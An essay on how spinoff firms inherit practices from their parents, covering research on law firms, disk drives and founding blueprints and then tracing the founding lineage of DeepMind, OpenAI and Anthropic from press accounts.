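To detect this kind of inheritance, we have to know what each parent was like. A researcher who only compared spinoffs with other start-ups would have concluded from these data that parentage was irrelevant.

The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the coefficients are too large to take literally. They imply that one group promoted women at 77 times the rate of firms without parents and the other at about one eighty-sixth of that rate. The standard error on the first estimate gives a range from about 14 times to more than 400. Only 18 of the offspring ever had a woman partner, while the models that cover only offspring estimate about thirty coefficients, so a few unusual firms could change the results a good deal. Phillips also used one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. The main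 results remained significant when he measured the histories in several other ways.

### The parent's record and the founder's experience

A founder could have picked up the parent firm's pattern through personal experience, or through routines that stayed in use after the woman who benefited from them had left. The first explanation builds on the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 argument that people become less prejudiced against a group when they work with its members as equals. Phillips extended this argument to working with women in senior positions.

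He separated the two by measuring both the share of the parent firm's history in which it had women partners and the years the founder had worked there alongside them. For example, a firm might promote a woman to partner in its fifth year and still have her in its twentieth, when an employee who joined in year fifteen leaves to start a new firm. The parent has had a woman partner for three quarters of its life, and the founder has worked with her for five years. If she had left in year ten, the firm's share would be one quarter and the founder would never have worked with her. About a quarter of the sample fit this second case.

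A founder's years working beside women partners had no significant effect on the promotion of women in the main sample. Years beside women associates seemed to make a founder less likely to promote a woman, but the effect lost significance once Phillips included the parent firm's history. Those two variables are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Among the 100 offspring founded entirely by men, personal contact had both of the effects he had predicted, though he advises caution because the smaller sample made the models less reliable. The parent's history predicted promotion in both analyses, and its recent history mattered more than its distant past.

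If this is right, a founder can pass on an attitude towards women that he never consciously formed. Phillips lists routines that could have this effect, including flexible hours and mentoring, which help women become partners, and heavy travel and a long wait for promotion, which make it harder for women with children. Founders are usually more worried about keeping the new firm alive than about whom to promote in eight years, so they may adopt their old firm's travel requirement because it wins clients.

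Even a founder who wants to support women could copy the parent's generous maternity leave without realizing that the parent's partners had held it against those who took it. Phillips cites research finding that the most family-friendly law firms had the worst record of making women partners. Anyone judging the new firm by its written policies would get the wrong impression of how it treats women.

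All of this is conjecture, because the directory contains nothing about mentoring, leave or travel. Phillips acknowledges that he did not identify the transfer of any specific routine. He observed the parent's record and the offspring's promotions, and inferred the link between them. That link could have been a routine, or a belief that the founder absorbed from male or female colleagues.

He did test indirectly whether founders take routines with them as a bundle. If they do, a new firm that resembles its parent in one respect should resemble it in others. He used the ratio of associates to partners, which earlier research had linked to a law firm's strategy and the way it manages staff. The more an offspring's ratio differed from its parent's, the less the parent's history of women partners affected the offspring. This result was only just significant in a one-tailed test, and the matching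 result for women associates wasn't significant. The findings fit the idea of a bundle but are weak evidence for it.

### Why junior founders copied more

Former associates followed the parent's pattern much more closely than former partners did. Phillips estimates that the effect of a parent having women partners for half its life was 2.84 times as strong when the founder had been an associate rather than a partner. The figure for women associates is 3.31. These numbers appear to be ratios of coefficients before they are exponentiated into rates, so they don't mean that former associates promoted women three times as often.

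Phillips gives two reasons. Associates have typically worked at only one firm and have never had to consider another way of running it. They are also unknown to clients, and a new firm may look more trustworthy if it resembles an established one. Partners have debated alternatives, and many leave because they want to do things differently. Craig Johnson, for example, left Wilson Sonsini, the leading law firm in Silicon Valley, to start the Venture Law Group because he wanted to change how lawyers worked together, became partners and divided the profits. Yet he kept part of what he had learned at his old firm. According to press accounts, clients noticed no change in how the new firm dealt with them.

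However, in the 2002 study Phillips found that firms founded by name partners were more similar to their parents than other offspring were, both in the areas of law they practised and in their ratio of associates to partners. In 2005 he treated that ratio as a sign of how much founders had copied. He argues that senior lawyers keep the routines connected with clients and change the rest. That could account for the areas of law, but the ratio is supposed to reflect how a firm organizes its work, which he says partners change. The effect of a founder's seniority on copying seems to depend on the trait.

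### Other industries and other practices

Law firms are a good place to look for inheritance. Phillips expects it to be strongest where the way work is organized is central to a firm's identity and founders can easily take it with them. A law firm has little besides its people, and it can do almost nothing to stop them from using what they know. Its spinoffs are also small. The founders' previous employer should matter less in an industry where machinery or regulation determines how people work.

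Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein (2019), in *Falling Not Far from the Tree*, measured organizational practices more directly, using a survey and official registers to compare each start-up's practices with those of its parent and of other established organizations. Start-ups' practices overlapped almost 10% more with their parents' than with those of other established firms. About 70% of the comparisons with other organizations showed less similarity than the average start-up had with its parent. If parentage made no difference, we would expect around half to do so.

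This is evidence of a heritage effect, and they describe it as strong evidence, but the effect is modest. In about 30% of cases, an unrelated organization was at least as similar to the start-up as a typical parent would be. Someone who tried to identify a start-up's parent from its practices alone would often get it wrong. This helps put claims about particular companies in proportion, since many other firms probably share most of what a spinoff has in common with its parent.

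Founders were also more likely to transfer a practice if it was valuable to a start-up, fitted its needs, was clearly defined and worked for reasons people could easily see. A bonus formula fits that description better than a knack for noticing when a colleague can't handle their work. Similarly, Furlan and Grandinetti argue on theoretical grounds that founders can rebuild a routine most easily when they understand all of it.

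The comparison with genes fails here too. Howard (2012) observes in *Organizational Genealogy*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews the field, that the founders of a new firm can to some extent choose its genes. He also applies the biologists' distinction between genotype, the information an organism inherits, and phenotype, its observable form. In a firm, the genotype would be the knowledge and routines that its members carry, while survival, promotions and most other things a researcher can count belong to the phenotype. Howard concluded that the field had not yet established exactly what passes from parent to offspring.

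*Variation in organizational practices* (Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein, 2020), a follow-up using a sample of Danish organizations, found that newer organizations differed more from one another, while established ones tended to converge on similar practices. Phillips had predicted that if founders copy their parent firms, and the copies survive better, an industry should become more uniform as spinoffs multiply, much as inbreeding reduces variety in a small population of animals. The Danish pattern suggests that much of the uniformity develops after founding, perhaps because firms copy each other or because the unusual ones fail. If so, a similarity between two ten-year-old firms is weaker evidence of inheritance than the same similarity between a parent and a spinoff in its first year.

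*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2004) examined technical know-how in spinoffs among makers of computer disk drives. The more capable the parent was when the founders left, the more know-how the spinoff had and the better its chances of survival. This resembles Klepper's result for chip makers. But Klepper's model predicts that better firms have more spinoffs, whereas disk drive makers that were strong both in technology and in pioneering new markets had fewer than those strong in only one. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by arguing that employees leave when their firm has knowledge it isn't using. A well-run parent might therefore have a lot of know-how to pass on but produce few spinoffs.

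### Does the founding model last?

An inherited practice counts as an imprint only if it survives inside the new firm. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, run by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, examined this survival among young technology firms in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. The researchers asked founders how they had originally pictured the organization and sorted the answers into types called blueprints.

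Each blueprint combines an approach to hiring, a form of control and an intended reason for employees to stay at the firm. That reason is a sense of belonging in the commitment blueprint and money in the autocratic one. The other common combinations are the star, engineering and bureaucratic blueprints.

Baron, Burton and Hannan (2001), in *Labor Pains*, found that more employees left after a firm changed its blueprint, especially those who had been there longest, and that this turnover hurt the firm's later performance. Haveman and David report that firms that made such a change also failed more often. The longest-serving employees had joined under the original blueprint and presumably had the most invested in it. When they leave, the firm loses the people who could teach the old habits to newcomers, so a culture could disappear faster than the formal change would suggest.

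Poor performance could again have caused both the change and the departures. These findings also concern how long a founding model lasts, not where the founders got it. They support the part of the argument about what happens after a firm opens, while the law firm studies address what happens before it opens.

### Learned at the parent, or brought to it?

Sorting, in which people choose employers that already share their views, could confound every study described here. For example, lawyers who think women should be partners might prefer to work at firms that already have some, then years later start their own firms and promote women. The parent firm's record would predict the offspring's even if the lawyers had learned nothing there.

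To check whether founders had simply picked firms that matched their views, Phillips recorded the share of women among the parent's partners and associates in the year each founder joined. If founders had done so, accounting for these shares should have removed the effect of the parent's history, but the effect remained. The share of women partners when the founder joined was also a significant predictor, though, which Phillips takes as a sign that some lawyers did choose employers that matched their views.

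That reading is plausible, though not the only one. A lawyer's first months at a firm might leave a lasting impression, in which case part of the effect he attributes to choice is learning. The measure is also crude. The share of women partners when a founder joined a firm averaged 1%, so it was presumably zero for most founders. Among those founders, the measure can't distinguish a young lawyer who cared about the question from one who had never thought about it.

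A deeper problem with using the parent's long history as evidence of learning is that applicants can find out a firm's reputation before taking the job, and may choose the firm because of it. It is much harder for them to choose what happens after they arrive, so their experience there is a better test of whether the firm changed them. The closest measure of that experience is the number of years a founder worked with women partners, which had no significant effect in the main sample. However, the parent's recent history had a stronger influence, which is some evidence of learning because the founder is more likely to have been at the firm in those years. Inheritance is a reasonable interpretation of the law firm results, but they don't exclude a large role for sorting.

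The same problem affects the other studies. People may take jobs at firms whose practices already suit them, which would produce some of the overlap that Feldman and colleagues observed. Able engineers may seek out able disk drive makers. A better design would use a parent firm that changed a practice for an outside reason, such as a court order, and compare founders who left shortly before the change with those who left shortly after. Both groups would have joined the firm under the old practice. If only the later group set up the new practice at their own firms, their original choice of employer could hardly explain the difference.

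People also choose whether to leave a firm, and Phillips checked one way this selection could have affected his results. He estimated how often lawyers left each firm to found another, and found that firms with women partners or associates were no more likely to become parent firms than those without. His results are therefore unlikely to reflect one kind of firm producing an unusual number of founders.

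But the check compares firms and does not account for which of their lawyers left. Suppose two firms each lose one partner to a new venture. One partner had argued for years that the firm should promote women, and the other had opposed it. The two firms have produced equal numbers of founders, but their offspring will probably treat women very differently. The directory does not list reasons for leaving, and Phillips could not determine whether a particular associate had left in frustration or been fired.

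## What happens when founders leave because they disagree?

People who leave a company over a disagreement belong to a faction, often the one that lost the argument, so they are not a typical sample of its employees. Suppose half of a firm's engineers want to test a product for another six months and the other half want to sell it now. The firm's practice will probably fall in between. If either half left to start a new company, the spinoff could differ from its parent on the first day, even though none of its founders had changed their minds.

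When founders leave over a disagreement, a researcher who compares their spinoff with the parent's average might conclude that they inherited nothing, or that they were reacting against the parent. But the founders may have learned their habits from each other while they worked there, and so inherited the culture of one group inside the parent. Or they may have held their views before the parent hired them, which would be sorting rather than inheritance. How often this problem arises depends on how many spinoffs begin with a disagreement and what the disagreement is about.

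### When leaving pays

Klepper and the economist Peter Thompson developed a theory of such departures in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, a 2009 working paper published in a journal in 2010. They start with the explanations economists already had. An employee might hide a valuable discovery because the employer wouldn't reward it properly. The employer might know about the discovery but have little use for it, perhaps because it would compete with a product the firm already sells. Or employees might learn the business at a successful firm and then go into it themselves. None of these explanations involves people who honestly disagree about what their firm should do.

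In their model, a team of managers has to choose one strategy, x. There is a best strategy, θ, but nobody knows what it is. The firm's value is

v = A − (θ − x)²

where A is what the firm would be worth if it got the strategy exactly right. Because the error is squared, missing the target by twice as much costs four times as much.

All the managers start with the same best guess. In every period each of them receives some imperfect information about θ, revises their estimate and tells the others. The firm then adopts a weighted average of the estimates, in which influential managers count for more. A manager's disagreement, Δ, is the gap between their own estimate and the strategy the firm adopts. In that manager's opinion, the firm is worth Δ² less than it could be. If starting a new firm costs k, the manager leaves as soon as

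Δ² ≥ k.

Suppose one manager thinks the firm should test a new product for 12 months, and the others all think six. If that manager's opinion has a weight of 20%, the firm tests for 7.2 months. The gap is 4.8 and its square is about 23, which is below a k of 25, so the manager stays. Then a new owner cuts the manager's weight to 10%. Testing falls to 6.6 months, the squared gap rises to about 29, and the manager leaves, even though nobody has changed their mind about testing.

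The hard part was explaining why the managers would still disagree after talking to each other. In *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, an early version of the theory, Klepper and Thompson (2005) point out that "disagreements are not possible among rational actors that talk to each other". If everyone reports honestly and knows how reliable the others' information is, their estimates should converge. The later paper therefore assumes that in some firms one manager has better information than the rest, who don't realize it and give every report equal weight. The better-informed manager gives their own information more weight. The size of the advantage is α, which lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.4, that manager's information has 40% less variance than anyone else's.

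In this model, a firm never has a spinoff if it has no such person or if that person makes all the decisions. In the remaining firms, spinoffs are rare at first because nobody has seen enough evidence to move far from the shared starting guess. They become more likely as the estimates diverge, then less likely again as everyone's estimates approach the right answer. Acquisitions and new chief executives make spinoffs more likely, either by reducing a manager's influence, as in the testing example, or by changing which strategy is best.

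### How well the model fits

Klepper and Thompson compared the model with five patterns from earlier research. Spinoffs are most common when the parent is middle-aged, and in several industries the rate peaks at about 14 years. They are also more common around acquisitions and changes of chief executive. Better firms have more spinoffs, and those spinoffs perform better. Spinoffs in general also outperform other start-ups. The model reproduces all five patterns, though some only in numerical examples. However, Klepper and Thompson designed it to explain these patterns, so the match is not an independent test. The patterns also have exceptions, such as in disk drives and tyres, where the spinoff rate did not rise with the parent's age in the same way.

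Their account of why good parent firms have good spinoffs matters especially for the question of inheritance. In the model, the same well-informed person improves the parent's decisions before leaving and the spinoff's decisions afterwards. The two firms' performance is therefore correlated even though the founder learned nothing from the parent that its other managers did not also know. Klepper's finding that the leading chip makers had the most successful spinoffs also fits this account.

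The more direct evidence comes from short histories of 30 prominent spinoffs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. At Olds Motor Works, the sales manager and chief engineer proposed a four-cylinder car and left in 1906 when the owners withdrew their support at the last minute. Spectra-Physics considered making a smaller version of the laser used in scanners but decided against it. One of its research managers left to help start Uniphase, which succeeded with hand-held scanners. As head of research at Fairchild, Gordon Moore did not see the full potential of integrated circuits, and two groups left to found Amelco and Signetics.

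Strategic disagreement was a reason for founding only five of the 13 chip companies on the list, including Fairchild itself, whose founders had left Shockley. Most of the others involved conflicts with management, often after an outsider had taken over, and two of those also involved stock options. Jerry Sanders, for example, started AMD after clashing with the chief executive Fairchild had brought in from Motorola. The subject of the quarrel affects what we should expect the spinoff to be like. People who leave over testing almost certainly hold a different range of opinions about it from the colleagues they left behind, but people who leave together over stock options may hold the same range, so their firm could start out close to the parent's average on testing.

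These histories rely partly on the founders' own testimony, and a founder whose idea made money has good reason to remember the quarrel as being about the idea. The list also consists mostly of successful companies. *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee, 2018) cites growing evidence that employees often tell their employers about their ideas and leave when the firm isn't interested. That counts against the theory that founders hide their discoveries, but some of the evidence is Klepper and Thompson's own. *Jewels in the crown*, a study of how employees become founders, reports that few researchers have examined founders' motives empirically.

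*Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit as the capital* (Klepper, 2007) tests the theory more broadly, using the origins, locations and lifespans of every car maker that entered the American industry between 1895 and 1966. These data can show whether firms entered and survived as the theory predicts, but not what their founders had argued about.

The model also isn't evidence that people who leave over a disagreement are usually right, because Klepper and Thompson assume that the dissenter is better informed. They acknowledge that the superior performance of spinoffs is "virtually built into the model". In earlier work they had assumed instead that everybody is overconfident in their own information, which would also lead people to quarrel and leave.

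### Leaving to keep the old way

In most of these cases, the founders wanted something new and the parent refused. But Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, point to many historical examples of spinoffs that continued with old ideas their parents were giving up. In their model, a team of managers is considering a switch from its current technology to another whose value nobody knows. If the managers come to disagree strongly enough about the switch, some of them leave, either to adopt the new technology or to keep the old one.

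One of the laser companies in Klepper and Thompson's list fits this description. After an internal dispute, Xerox stopped making helium-cadmium lasers, and some of its technical employees left to found Omnichrome and carry on making them. Anyone who compared the two companies a year later would have found that only Omnichrome made these lasers, even though making them was the main thing it had inherited from Xerox.

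The same could happen with a safety practice. A manufacturer might abandon a slow inspection procedure, and its inspectors might leave to start a firm that keeps it. These founders would be continuing what they learned at the parent before it changed, even though they would look like rebels. To recognize this as inheritance, we would have to compare the spinoff with the parent as it was before the dispute. The founders' statements could easily mislead us, since people who leave in protest tend to talk about what they reject.

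### What happens to the parent

The departure of a faction also changes the parent. *A Good Riddance?* (McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee, 2009) found that among hard disk drive makers, having a spinoff improved the parent's technological performance on average. The usual expectation is that the parent suffers because it loses important staff and its routines are disrupted.

The effect on the parent depended on how advanced the spinoff's technology was and how long ago the founders had left. Parents of technologically sophisticated spinoffs performed worse at first but eventually overtook firms that had no spinoffs. Both the initial decline and the later gain were larger when the spinoff was more successful. McKendrick and his colleagues argue that established firms struggle to adapt as the world around them changes, and that losing people can force them to adjust in useful ways. They also suggest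 that a successful spinoff improves the parent's reputation among job seekers, who see it as a good place for future founders to work.

This is compatible with Phillips's less encouraging finding that law firms were much more likely to fail just after losing people to a new venture. Phillips measured survival, and a parent that fails soon after the split cannot improve later. The initial decline may also have begun before anyone left. In Klepper and Thompson's model, parents fall behind similar firms before a spinoff, because a large disagreement usually means that some managers have misread the situation.

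The later gain is harder to explain with that model, since the parent has just lost its best-informed manager. Parents may be imitating their successful spinoffs, a possibility Klepper and Thompson mention in passing. Practices would then pass from spinoff to parent, which could make the two firms look alike several years after the split. A historian who noticed the likeness but did not check the dates might credit the parent with a practice the spinoff had invented.

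None of this measures culture directly. A disk drive maker could improve its technology after a split and become either more or less careful about hazards. But if losing a faction makes it easier for a firm to change course, losing its most cautious people may make it easier for the firm to become less cautious.

### An invented example: a firm of 200

The following numbers are made up, and the example treats concern for safety as something we could measure on a scale from 0 to 10. A firm has 200 employees whose average score is 5. Fifteen of them, with an average of 8, leave to start a new firm. The average among the remaining 185 is

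(200 × 5 − 15 × 8) / 185 ≈ 4.76.

Average concern about safety has fallen slightly at the parent and starts at 8 at the offspring. The two are now more than three points apart, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

Suppose the offspring hires 135 people and grows to 150. The founders are then a tenth of the staff, so the offspring's average is 0.1 × 8 plus 0.9 times the average of the new hires. Three ways of growing give quite different results.

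| How the offspring grows | Average of the hires once they have settled in | Average of the whole firm |
|---|---|---|
| It hires people who average 5, and they keep their views | 5 | 5.3 |
| It looks for people who care about safety, and finds hires who average 7 | 7 | 7.1 |
| It hires people who average 5, and they move halfway towards the founders' 8 | 6.5 | 6.65 |

Harrison and Carroll (2021), in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, use computer simulations to study this process in much more detail. They model how an organization keeps its culture through hiring, socialization (how colleagues influence people after they join) and turnover. They argue that research on culture has concentrated on socialization and neglected the effects of people arriving and leaving. A Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006) article about the model also mentions how fast the firm grows and how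 selectively it hires.

In the table, the first firm grows without selecting or socializing anyone, and its average moves 90% of the way to 5. The second relies on selective hiring and the third on socialization. Turnover makes little difference to the averages at this stage. If ten of the 15 founders left and the firm replaced them the way it had hired everyone else, the three averages would fall only to about 5.1, 7.0 and 6.6. But the founders may well be the people who choose recruits and teach them what to care about, so their departure could matter much more than it does in this calculation.

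Whom the newcomers learn from also matters. The third firm does fairly well because every recruit is assumed to move towards the founders' original 8. That is optimistic for the hundredth recruit, who may rarely meet a founder. Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* describes a model in which every member of an organization influences every other member, with a strength that depends on how similar the two people are. To bring the invented example closer to this model, suppose each recruit instead moves halfway towards the firm's average on the day they join. That average falls as the firm grows, to just under 6 by the time it has 150 people.

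These simulations and sums show only what could happen, so we also need data from real companies. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied 6,917 companies between 2002 and 2021, scoring each company's culture from the language used in its calls with investors. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher when it went public scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher in later years. Employees whose values fitted the company poorly were more likely to leave. Such turnover would help the offspring in the example, since mostly low scorers would leave.

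The measurements are crude. The researchers scored innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, but not safety, and executives have reasons to sound good on a call with investors. The researchers also had to estimate employees' values from their countries of origin. And most companies are several years old by the time they sell shares, so much of the dilution in the example would already have happened.

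An observer who arrives when the invented firm has 150 people could easily get its history wrong. The first firm's average of 5.3 is close to the parent's old average of 5 because both hire from the same population, but the observer might mistake the similarity for inheritance. The second and third firms are less than half a point apart, although one selects people who already care about safety and the other changes people who don't. Surveying recruits in their first week and again two years later would show which was happening, but a single survey of the whole staff would not.

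### Dating the founders' beliefs

To recognize sorting, we need evidence of what the founders believed before they joined the parent. Earlier publications, talks and choices of job are better evidence than interviews given after the split, when everybody knows how the argument ended. For the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic, the relevant evidence is what they wrote before they joined OpenAI.

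If the founders' conviction first appears after several years at the parent, the parent's practice at the time should show whether they were continuing it or reacting against it. It helps if they can name the experience that changed their minds, as Moore did when he explained why Intel had no separate research laboratory. A memo from the time that mentions the experience is better evidence, because someone who lost a struggle for control may later describe the struggle as a matter of principle.

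The founders' teammates who stayed at the parent company are a useful comparison. If working on its testing team made people cautious, these teammates should also be more cautious than employees in other departments. If only the founders were more cautious, their time on the team probably wasn't the reason. This comparison isn't decisive either, because cautious people may have asked to join the team. It would be more convincing if the company had assigned people to teams for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a reorganization.

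Li and colleagues faced the same difficulty in studying chief executives who moved between companies. Among executives who had spent at least three years at each of two firms, they found that the old employer's culture was associated with policies at the new one, which they interpret as the old firm's influence on the executive. But they also found that companies tend to appoint chief executives whose values match their own, and that poor matches are more likely to end within three years. Some of the executives may have been hired because they already suited the new firm, and some may have chosen the old one for the same reason.

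Finally, a belief and the method for acting on it can have different origins. A founder might care about safety before joining the parent, learn to run a particular test there, and watch a manager ignore the results. At the new firm, the founder might then give testers the power to stop a launch. The belief would come from sorting, the test from inheritance, and the testers' power from reaction. We would miss these differences if we asked only whether the new firm had inherited its parent's safety culture.

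## Are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a line of descent?

Anthropic is a spinoff of OpenAI, but OpenAI is not a spinoff of DeepMind. OpenAI's research director came from Google, and its chief technology officer came from a payments company. Elon Musk, one of its two chairmen, had invested in DeepMind and tried to stop Google from buying it.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers at University College London, and the new company had no obvious parent company. According to R&D World's timeline *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, DeepMind soon began training software to play Atari games using only the pixels and the score. Elon Musk invested $5 million to keep track of the technology. Google bought the company in January 2014.

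### Who founded OpenAI?

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, listing Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and seven other founding members: Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. Musk and Sam Altman were co-chairs. R&D World counts all eleven as co-founders.

The announcement names an earlier employer only for Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. That day, Fortune (2015) described Sutskever as a former Google research scientist. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a fund for start-ups, and Blackwell had a background there and in robotics. Karpathy had created a course on neural networks at Stanford.

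None of the eleven appears to have been a regular employee of DeepMind. Karpathy had interned there for a summer as a doctoral student. An intern can pick up some of a laboratory's habits but is unlikely to see how its managers make decisions. Little is recorded about the earlier careers of some of the others. R&D World, for example, says only that Vagata had an engineering background.

Google is a better candidate than DeepMind for OpenAI's parent. Sutskever had worked for Google itself, not for DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought. Musk recruited him personally and called him "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful." Klepper's rule traces a spinoff to its primary founder's last employer, so OpenAI is a Google spinoff if Sutskever was the primary founder. If it was Brockman, who came from Stripe, or Altman, OpenAI isn't a spinoff at all, because neither man's last employer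 was in the same industry. It isn't obvious which of the three was the primary founder. University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research* traces the plan to a restaurant dinner in California that Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk all attended.

### A counterweight to Google

Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. In late 2013 he and another investor put together a rival bid and pressed Hassabis to accept it in an hour-long Skype call. When Google won, its co-founder Larry Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. The council met once, and Musk concluded that it was worthless. Page later called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Musk has testified that this exchange helped motivate him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

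Musk gave that testimony after falling out with OpenAI. His lawsuit accused the company of abandoning its founding mission, so he had a reason to describe the mission as opposition to a powerful corporation. OpenAI's founding announcement mentions neither Google nor DeepMind. In it, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI, as a non-profit, would aim to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. That aim is consistent with Musk's account, but a group with no particular grievance against Google could also have had it.

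If Musk's account is right, OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind, a company its founders had not worked for. Moore reacted against Fairchild's separate research laboratory after running it for years, whereas Musk knew DeepMind as an investor and a worried outsider, and he objected mainly to who would control it. His objection could explain why OpenAI started as a non-profit, but we can infer little from it about how OpenAI's researchers worked day to day. Any habit that OpenAI and DeepMind turn out to share is more likely to come from hiring, copying or a common source than from anything the founders learned inside DeepMind.

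### How many people founded Anthropic?

Some sources list seven Anthropic co-founders and others eight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, refers to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders." *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) names the five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

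Other lists include an eighth name, Ben Mann, who helped develop the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to the filing that he has been there since the founding in January 2021 and is "often referred to as a co-founder." However, he isn't in the group that will decide how to vote the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of shareholder votes. Twelve days before the filing, Anthropic called him a co-founder when it opened its Singapore office. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) calls Mann a co-founder but also refers to "all seven co-founders."

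Anthropic therefore formally has seven founders, with Mann as an eighth member of the founding group. Counting him does not change Anthropic's parentage, because he also came from OpenAI.

More people left OpenAI than just Anthropic's founders. In December 2020, OpenAI's *Organizational update* announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues." Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* puts the number who left with him at six. A Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, reports that the two Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen" others. In an online discussion of the news, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, readers compiled a list from tweets and LinkedIn profiles. Besides the Amodeis, it lists eight people who left around that time and a ninth who had his own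 separate project. Mint's figure probably covers only the co-founders, while the larger counts include early employees.

The group had worked together on GPT-2 and GPT-3. They had also studied scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training data, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Furlan and Grandinetti think that transferring a complicated routine may require moving a whole team. Anthropic's founders came closer to that than a lone founder could, although Alec Radford, who led the language project with Daniela Amodei, is not on the readers' list.

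Six of Anthropic's seven founders left jobs at OpenAI. The seventh, Kaplan, has been a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University since 2012 and worked for OpenAI as a research consultant, so the usual description of seven people who quit OpenAI is not strictly accurate.

### Google before OpenAI

Four of the seven had also worked at Google. Dario Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics and worked on AI at the Chinese search company Baidu and then at Google before joining OpenAI in 2016. Olah spent three years at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and joined OpenAI in 2018, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares*. Brown was one of OpenAI's first 20 employees, left for Google, and returned in 2018. Mann had been a software engineer at Google.

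Mint's account of Brown's career does not establish a direct link from DeepMind to Anthropic. It gives his employer between his two periods at OpenAI as "Google DeepMind," the name Google gave the group it formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. Profiles now use that name for people who worked in either, so Brown may not have worked at the original DeepMind.

The other founders had never worked for an AI company before OpenAI. Daniela Amodei had worked in politics and at Stripe, and Clark was a technology journalist. McCandlish had earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford in 2017 and then done research at Boston University, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026).

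Whether Google counts as a second parent of Anthropic depends on the rule. Klepper's rule counts only OpenAI, because Dario Amodei last worked there. Phillips's rule for law firms goes back three years, so it might also include Google. Olah and Brown joined or rejoined OpenAI in 2018, and if they stayed at Google until then, they could have left it less than three years before January 2021. Google would count on a chart like the ones for Fairchild, where one founder's old job is enough to draw a line.

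A research habit that OpenAI and Anthropic share could have come from Google. Sutskever worked there before he helped set up OpenAI, and Dario Amodei worked there before he led research at OpenAI and then founded Anthropic. If the habit did come from Google, OpenAI only passed it on.

Some of the founders also knew each other before they worked at OpenAI. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that Kaplan and Olah had shared a house with the Amodeis in San Francisco and that Dario had tutored Olah in mathematics. Friends may change employers together because they already agree, so the founders' leaving OpenAI together is weaker evidence that OpenAI shaped their views than it would be if they had met there.

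### Why did they leave?

Dario Amodei has said he had a particular vision of how to bring AI into the world. He argued against staying at OpenAI to fight for it, saying, "It is incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision." He says he did not object to selling AI and had helped commercialize GPT-3, but wanted safety built in from the start. OpenAI's statement when he left did not mention a dispute. It said the new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research."

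The account by Hagey and Jin adds years of personal conflict. It draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. In 2017, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed, and 10% to 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the way they were fired was needlessly cruel. Later that year, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell artificial general intelligence (a system roughly as capable as a person at most kinds of work) to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this would be close to treason and considered resigning.

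After Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. The Amodeis won a long fight over whether Brockman could work on the language models. Amodei also resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and when he became a vice president, Altman promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever had. In early 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied.

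At the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks there, he wrote a memo contrasting companies that improve the world by selling products with companies that exist for the public good. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises the account and notes that it contains plenty of evidence for both the safety explanation and the personal one. The two are hard to separate because, as in Klepper and Thompson's model, a manager needs influence to move the firm towards the strategy they favour. Someone who cared only about safety or only about status would have wanted to report to the board.

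The account also gives evidence of what Amodei believed before OpenAI hired him. In early 2016, he and his housemate Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy that took the dangers of AI seriously, argued with Brockman about what to tell the public. Brockman wanted to inform every American about what was coming, while Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first. If people remember the conversation correctly, part of the disagreement began before Amodei joined OpenAI and would count as sorting. But they described it a decade later, when Amodei and Brockman were leading rival companies.

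### The wider family tree

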